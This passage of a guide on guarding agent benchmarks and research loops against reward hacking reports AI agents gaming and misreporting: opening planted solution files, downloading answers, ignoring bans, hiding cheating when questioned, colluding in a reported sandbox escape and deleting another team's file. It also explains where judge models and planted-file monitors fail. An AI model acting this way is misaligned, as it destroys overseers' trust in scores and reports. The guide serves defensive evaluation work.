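Failed runs are worth reading too, because they can show that a grader is too strict. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends running agents in batches of five and deciding whether each failure came from a hard task or an unfair one. A failure may be unfair because the instructions left something out or because the tests required more than the task did. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a selection of 82 tasks from 6,627 candidates, notes that a task no frontier agent solves is often broken. If no agent ever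 reaches the lender's 84.0%, the builder should check the grader again before blaming the agents.

A person can't read thousands of transcripts, so most builders will need a model to sort them. Harbor publishes RewardHackBench, a test for such models with 1,000 labelled transcripts. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, caught 466 of 467 cases in which the cheating came from the agent's harness. It also caught 366 of 370 in which the agent exploited the task itself, with two false alarms.

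Those results are very good, but only 154 of the 1,000 transcripts are clean, whereas most real runs are. The two false alarms came from 158 transcripts without cheating, a rate of about 1.3%. If ten of the lender's next 1,000 runs involved cheating, the reviewer would flag nearly all ten and about 12 or 13 of the other 990, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The 1.3% is also a rough estimate, since two false alarms in 158 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 4.5%.

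People therefore have to check the runs that the reviewer flags and some of the runs it clears. Zhong and colleagues found no false alarms when they read transcripts from 49 tasks in which their judging model had reported an exploit. That check can't reveal attacks that the model missed. If someone at the lender reads 60 randomly chosen runs that the reviewer cleared and finds no cheating, the true rate among cleared runs could still be as high as 5%.

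The builder can also test the reviewer on known attacks before relying on it. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) provides transcripts of successful attacks from more than 40,000 adversarial trials, including stripped-down versions for testing detection.

Some cheating leaves little trace in a transcript. An agent can present a published answer it remembers as its own work, and a training script can open a file without the contents appearing in the log. Transcript review also happens after the run, so a false result may already have influenced a decision by the time someone discovers it.

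### Planted shortcuts

A planted shortcut makes one kind of cheating easy to detect. The test's builder leaves a tempting file where the agent can find it and logs any access, so no one has to interpret the transcript to know that the agent opened it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced the method and first tried it on simple games.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied it to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They added a folder called admin that held the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what the files were for. The operating system logged each time anything read or changed those files. Five agents attempted every task under five versions of the prompt. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files under four of those prompts.

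| Model | No warning | Warned that an unintended shortcut may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because a builder who knew of a specific leak would close it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models but didn't help with Gemini. Precise instructions worked much better, though not perfectly. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the planted scripts, then reasoned that a ban on reading them might not cover executing them.

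The figures for runs without a warning need careful reading because the alarm records any access to the files, whether or not the agent was being dishonest. The note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid anyone to open them, and an agent that searches its whole workspace could set off the alarm without looking for answers. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to start again without them.

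The rates also miss any cheating that doesn't involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues call them a lower bound on reward hacking. Results for one shortcut don't carry over to others, either. When the researchers ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where a pass requires cheating, GLM-5.2 cheated least, although it had opened the planted files most often.

For the lender, the bait could be a file that looks like an old copy of the test outcomes but contains invented ones. A model that relied on it would do worse on test.csv. Among the agents that opened planted files under the general warning, half first did so in the first quarter of the run. The harness could therefore stop a run when the alarm goes off and save most of its cost. A reviewer should still read the transcript before concluding that the agent cheated.

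### Terminal-Bench's rules for its leaderboard

Public leaderboards are also vulnerable to cheating by the people who submit results, because they run the agents themselves. After several incidents, Terminal-Bench announced stricter rules for its version 2.0 leaderboard in April 2026. The rules distinguish reward hacking, in which the model exploits a loophole, most often by finding a solution online, from cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about particular tasks.

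Submitters must provide a transcript of every run that passed, and a judging model checks them all. A run with reward hacking scores zero. Cheating leads to immediate removal of the whole submission, and the organisers decide case by case whether the submitter may return. Submitters can challenge a finding, which is important when it originates with a model. The organisers promised to publish the judge so that submitters could check their runs in advance.

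The published cases show why the rules treat models and submitters differently. ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions in several runs, and the organisers changed the scores for those runs to zero. QuantFlow uploaded the tests along with its agent and said this was an accident. It lost its place but could submit again.

OpenBlock first broke the rules by changing the time limits. Its corrected results still ranked first, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The organisers later removed OpenBlock because its agent program contained encrypted solutions.

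That last case would be hard to catch with the new rules, because a solution hidden inside the agent's program may appear in a transcript as the agent's own work, and the submitter supplies the transcript. Terminal-Bench runs automatic checks for altered settings and otherwise relies on other users to report suspicious results. The judge also reads only runs that passed, so it will miss any task that rejects good work. If the lender wants to compare agents from outside suppliers, it should run them in its own harness on its own loans, so that it controls the transcripts, time limits and test data.

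## Costs, upkeep and when weaker protection is enough

Protection takes time to build and run, and some of it gets in the way of honest work. A builder deciding how much to use has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm of acting on a false score.

### What protection costs

Computing time is usually the smallest expense. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, trusted scoring increased running time by about 2% to 31%, and the judging model accounted for about 8% of the bill for Anthropic's music program.

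Engineering costs more, and the work continues after the first run. The lender needs one sandbox image for the agent and another for the grader, with matching library versions in both. When a library needs a security fix, someone has to update both images and rerun the known submissions. A grader can also break without anyone changing it. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes environments that drift because software they depend on changes after the benchmark's release. The lender can catch this by rerunning its known submissions every week, which takes a few minutes.

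Slower feedback matters most when experiments are short. Suppose a fresh grading sandbox adds 30 seconds to each score. Autoresearch's experiments last five minutes, so it would run about 91 in a night instead of 100. The same delay would hardly affect a training run that takes a day and a half.

Locking a grader also preserves any mistakes in it, which is the easiest drawback to overlook. If evaluate.py miscounts and nobody may edit it, the error affects every later experiment, and the agent may spend days trying to improve a faulty score.

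### Hugging Face's data-mixture project

This happened at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets. In *Autoresearch for Data*, Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 5 a budget of 11,000 hours on H100 processors to find the best mix of training data for a model that answers questions about images. The agent could filter, order and repeat examples from a pool of 24.2 million, import outside datasets, and have a second model write new questions and answers. The model being trained, the training code, the number of training steps and the ten benchmarks that scored each result were fixed.

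The agent had access to a command line, so the team needed a way to enforce this. They listed 39 files that determine the model, its training or its scores, including the library versions, the agent's instructions, the program that launches jobs and the code that removes benchmark images from the training data. They then made all of these files read-only. But the agent ran under the same user account that owned the files, so it could have restored write permission. Drugov and colleagues describe the read-only setting as a warning against accidental edits, not a security boundary.

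As a stronger check, the harness computed one SHA-256 digest over all the frozen files before launching any job and compared it with the expected value. If they differed, it launched nothing and stopped the loop until a person had inspected the change. It also refused any run with unrecorded edits to the code, so the team could trace every result to one version. Giving the agent its own user account would have taken little extra work.

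Halting suited this project because each experiment took about 38 hours. If a false alarm had stopped the loop for seven hours, the project's four machines together would have lost less than one experiment's worth of work, while autoresearch would have lost 84 experiments.

Over 64 sessions, the agent trained 19 models. The team ranked them by average score over the ten benchmarks, and the best scored 62.8%. The baseline, the strongest mixture the team had found in over 200,000 processor hours of earlier work, scored 58.8%.

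The script annotate.py, which has the second model write questions for images, was not on the list of frozen files, so the agent was allowed to edit it. The script couldn't read the datasets that the agent had imported, and in three sessions the agent asked a person to change it. Then the agent checked the list and the file's permissions, and wrote in its logbook, "It was ours the whole time." It added the missing feature, wrote nine tests, confirmed that the frozen files were unchanged and recorded the edit.

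The edit did no harm, but the agent had waited three sessions for permission it already had. An inventory that marks every file as writable, readable or hidden would have prevented the wait. To write one, the team would also have had to decide whether the agent should be able to edit this script, since it was the easiest way for test questions to get into the training data.

### The grader that rejected correct answers

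ScienceQA, one of the ten benchmarks, asks multiple-choice questions about science. For three days, its results contradicted what the agent expected. Many rejected answers began with the correct letter, so the agent suspected that the model was losing points by adding explanations. It designed two experiments to teach the model to answer more briefly, which used about 600 processor hours.

After more confusing results, the agent read the grading code. The grader accepted "B" alone and "B." followed by an explanation on the same line, but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. The agent then checked the other benchmarks and found that two of them gave "4" full marks and "4." half marks. It couldn't repair any of this itself, so it reported the faults, and the team rescored every run. The table shows the effect on experiment 5 at the end of training:

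| ScienceQA grader | Baseline | Experiment 5 | Lead of experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 64.6% | −4.6 points |
| Repaired | 76.0% | 77.6% | +1.6 points |

Experiment 5 had the best average of any run. Drugov and colleagues report that it beat the baseline on all ten benchmarks, but this is true only with the repaired grader. The repair changed its lead on ScienceQA by 6.2 points, which changed its average lead by about 0.6 points.

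The 6.2-point change in the lead is stronger evidence than the new lead of 1.6 points. The agent estimated that ScienceQA scores varied by about four points between saved versions of the same model, though the faulty grader may have caused some of that variation. Differences between saved versions don't affect the 6.2-point change, because both rows score the same two models.

The two experiments were still of some use. One of them trained the model on long answers first and short ones later, and the agent reused that order in run 11, which it finally judged the best. It chose run 11 over run 5 because the team had let it decide how to combine the benchmarks. The agent changed its formula several times, but the team could still compare the runs fairly because it kept its own average. Any builder who gives an agent this freedom should also keep a separate average.

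### What reading the grader gained and risked

The agent found these faults because it could read the grading code and the test questions. If the grader had been hidden, the agent would probably have kept changing the training data to fix a problem that didn't exist. Drugov and colleagues conclude that read access worked well in their project.

Drugov and colleagues also note that the agent could have copied benchmark questions and answers into the annotation tool and attached them to other images. The project's filter would have missed this because it compared only images. This risk did not affect the results, because the agent never trained a model on data from that tool. For future projects, they suggest having another model inspect every request to the tool.

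An agent can also fit its work to the test without copying anything, which is a less obvious risk. One agent read all 2,114 questions in one part of a benchmark called MME and found that 83.5% were about named people, landmarks, artworks or printed text, though it had expected them to test basic perception. It therefore designed a training mixture with much less general material, cutting ordinary visual questions from 22% to 12% and captions from 11% to 5%. This is sensible if users will ask similar questions. Otherwise, it raises the MME score more than it improves the model.

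A private score would help tell the two apart, but the project had none. For four of the benchmarks, the test answers are secret and scoring requires sending results to an outside service. The team used the public validation questions instead so it could score every model locally. Sending only the final model's results to those services would provide a private score with a small fraction of the work.

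The lender's agent can read evaluate.py but not test.csv, which keeps most of the benefit with less risk. Anyone could find the ScienceQA fault using the code and one made-up answer.

### What changed in Terminal-Bench 2.1

Faulty graders are common even in well-known benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automatic checks and a judging model, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, and released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points. In failed attempts at the changed tasks, 28.8% of the text that agents had processed was for tasks that proved solvable in the new version.

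The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed between the two versions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This is reassuring for the benchmark as a whole, but less so for someone choosing a single agent. One agent could fall six places while the others kept their order, and the correlation would still be about 0.96.

Scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 aren't comparable. If a supplier quotes a new agent's score on 2.1 beside an older agent's score on 2.0, up to 12 points of the difference may come from the repairs.

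The harness can make an even larger difference. With the same OpenAI model, switching from one harness to another lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the second harness was running out of time rather than making the model less capable. A version number should therefore cover the harness and the time limit as well as the tests.

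### How to change a locked grader

A good procedure has to let people repair mistakes without letting the agent choose its own grader. It also has to keep old and new scores comparable. These two cases suggest the following steps:

1. **Show the fault.** Whoever finds it, including the agent, submits an example that the grader gets wrong. The agent may suggest a repair but can't make it.
2. **Decide before seeing the new scores.** A person with no stake in the result judges the example on its own. If that person already knows that the repair would put experiment 5 ahead, it is harder to judge fairly.
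3. **Release a new version.** The builder gives the repaired grader a number and a new digest, keeps the old version, adds the example to the known submissions and runs them all.
4. **Rescore the old runs.** The harness applies the new version to the saved outputs of earlier runs, and always includes the baseline.
5. **Report both versions.** Each result carries its version number, and readers can see how much the repair changed it.
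6. **Review earlier decisions.** Someone checks whether the loop rejected a good edit, or kept a bad one, because of the fault.

Step 4 is the easiest to do halfway. Suppose the lender discovers that evaluate.py marks a loan as wrong whenever its points fall exactly on the cut-off. The existing scorecard uses round numbers, so this affects 14 loans that it had judged correctly. The new scorecard uses finer numbers and loses only two. The lender rescores both:

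| | Version 1 of evaluate.py | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scorecard | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| New scorecard | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Gain | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

The lender requires a gain of 2 points, so the new scorecard now fails by one loan. If the lender had rescored only the new scorecard, the gain would have looked like 3.3 points. The fixed pass mark of 84.0% has to change too, because the lender derived it from the existing scorecard's old score.

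Rescoring takes little work if the harness has saved every prediction, and 1,000 predictions take up very little space. To keep rescoring from becoming a way around the query budget, the lender should rescore only the versions it had already scored on test.csv and hide the results from the agent.

Each new version also makes older results harder to use, since someone has to rescore them or explain the difference. The lender can group small repairs into one release, but it should immediately release a fix for any fault that could change a decision.

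### Private tests and outside scrutiny

Buchanan and colleagues could find 28 faulty tasks because anyone can inspect Terminal-Bench. Public inspection also revealed that the repository history in SWE-bench Pro gave away solutions. Adams and colleagues found this weakness in several related benchmarks too, and worked with the maintainers on repairs. If those tasks had been secret, outsiders would have seen only the scores.

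A model can't learn answers that nobody has published. For this reason, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps the test items private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The company publishes its methods and every result, and accepts reports of errors, but outsiders can't discover that an item is unfair if they can't see it.

A builder can publish the grader's code and a few sample tasks that don't count towards the score, and keep the scored tasks private. This would be enough to expose a fault like the one in ScienceQA. It wouldn't expose an unclear instruction in a private task, so somebody independent should read those tasks under a confidentiality agreement. When the builder retires a set of tasks, it can publish them so that outsiders can check the old results.

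The lender has no reason to publish its customers' loan records. It can let its auditors read evaluate.py and test.csv, as long as they don't help build the scorecard.

### The case for steering the agent instead

Adams and colleagues doubt that isolation is the right approach for capable agents. They describe the task as "less a matter of locking down the environment and more about steering the agent". When they blocked some routes to published solutions, the agents just looked for others. They couldn't close the network completely because some tasks need downloads. A score earned without web search may also be a poor guide to how the agent will perform at work.

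One proposal is to tell the agent exactly what counts as cheating, then have judging models and people review how it reached its result. Training would penalise cheating even when the final answer is correct. A clear rule makes the penalty fair, because nobody can blame the cheating on an unclear task.

There is good evidence that some cheating comes from unclear tasks. MIRI cites a finding by Thaman that in 72% of reward hacking episodes, the model's reasoning included an explicit justification, which suggests that models often regard an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a chess task meant to measure "your ability". The model used an available chess program in all 20 runs and didn't mention it at the end. When Hoang added a short definition of ability as the model's own reasoning, it used the program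 in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the change is too large to be explained by chance.

Judging models can also partly replace hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking on programming problems. A judging model was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

Isolation can also fail badly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer during the July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test sandbox. A model with no tendency to cheat would have been safer than one that needed stronger isolation.

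### How often the newest models cheat

The strongest recent support for this view comes from Gray Swan, which launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and reports how often each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Faisal reports from it:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
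| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Claude's rate fell by more than two-thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so developers seem able to reduce cheating. But a recent release date doesn't guarantee a low rate. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out in the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra and is not among the lowest seven.

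The test also counts misbehavior other than tampering. In one scenario, an agent told to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates are uncertain, with an interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. A low average can also hide a serious problem, because a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a builder can look up the one closest to the job. The company pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

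A more serious doubt is whether models behave the same way outside a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with a planted shortcut. Adding a sentence that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The post describes these results as tentative, after only a few days of work. It also reports that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

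Anthropic's own audits suggest that this model often recognises tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Low rates in a test may therefore understate what happens in ordinary work, but nobody knows by how much.

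Cheating rates measured in single agents may also underestimate cheating in teams. Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated isn't a reliable check either. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests often didn't admit to cheating when questioned.

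### Why a low rate isn't enough for a long loop

Even if the rates are accurate, they apply to single runs, and a loop consists of many. If an agent cheats in a share q of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in k runs is

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Cheating rate per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
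| 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 14.1% | 78% | almost 100% |

A loop keeps whatever scores highest, so one cheat may decide the result. Agents probably face more temptation to cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios than in the lender's folder, so they may cheat less often in the folder, but a longer loop would offset that by giving them more chances.

Steering lowers q and is worth including in every set-up because it takes only one paragraph in the prompt. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an explicit ban cut the use of visible labels from 12 of 12 runs to one. But MIRI also describes agents that ignored such instructions while referring to them in their reasoning, so a loop that runs all night needs a grader that still works when the agent ignores the ban.

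The argument against locks is strongest for the network, because honest agents use it. It is weak for the grader, because keeping a pristine copy of evaluate.py takes nothing away from honest agents, who don't need to edit the official score. Adams and colleagues themselves cleaned the repository history and found that blocking GitHub worked for the SWE-bench family, so in practice they use both approaches.

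### Choosing the level

The lender can estimate whether a protection is worth its price. Suppose an engineer takes two days, or $1,600, to set up a pristine copy and a simple handoff. A false score would make the lender miss the real improvement from the first section, which caught six more defaults in 1,000 loans. At $5,000 per default, the lender would lose $30,000. The protection pays for itself if the chance of such a false score is above 1,600/30,000, or about 5%. If the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, the chance passes that level after seven runs. Even at a tenth of that rate, it takes only about 70 runs.

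The number of runs, the stakes and the amount of human review all affect the choice. In the table, each row adds to the protections in the row above:

| Kind of work | Number of runs | Human review | Protection to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prototype that is easy to undo | Up to about ten | A person reads every edit | Clear rules, and permission to stop and report a problem |
| An overnight hobby project | About 100 | A person reads the edits that the loop kept | A pristine grader that the harness runs itself |
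| An internal comparison of models | Dozens to hundreds | A person examines the winner | Hidden answers and one final score on fresh data |
| A scorecard that decides real loans | Any number | A person approves its release | A separate grading sandbox, a query budget, known submissions and versioned changes to the grader |
| Training a model on the scores | Thousands or more | People read a small sample | A restricted network, attacks on the grader and a model that reviews every transcript |
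| A contest between outside suppliers | Any number | The organiser checks disputed results | Private tasks, an independent audit and runs in the organiser's own harness |

The first row describes weak protection, but it is enough for much everyday work because most mistakes in such work are easy to undo. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A model classified about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Only 45 involved tampering with tests. The collection can't show how common such incidents are, because nobody has verified the reports and users can't report false scores they never notice.

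Human review counts as protection only if the reviewer can keep up with the agent. At five minutes per edit, reviewing autoresearch's 12 experiments an hour would take one person the full hour, and nobody would review the experiments run overnight. A person who reads only the agent's summary isn't reviewing the work, so the project belongs at least one row lower.

A project should also move down a row if its agents share a log, because one accepted cheat can then affect many runs. A model that cheats often needs more protection than one that rarely does, but the pristine grader is worth keeping even for a model that rarely cheats, since the lender can set it up in an afternoon.

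Projects tend to move into uses that need stronger protection without anyone deciding that they should. For example, someone at the lender may like the overnight scorecard and suggest using it for real applications. Its old score came from a weaker set-up, so the lender should first score it again with the protections for real loans, on data that the agent has never seen.
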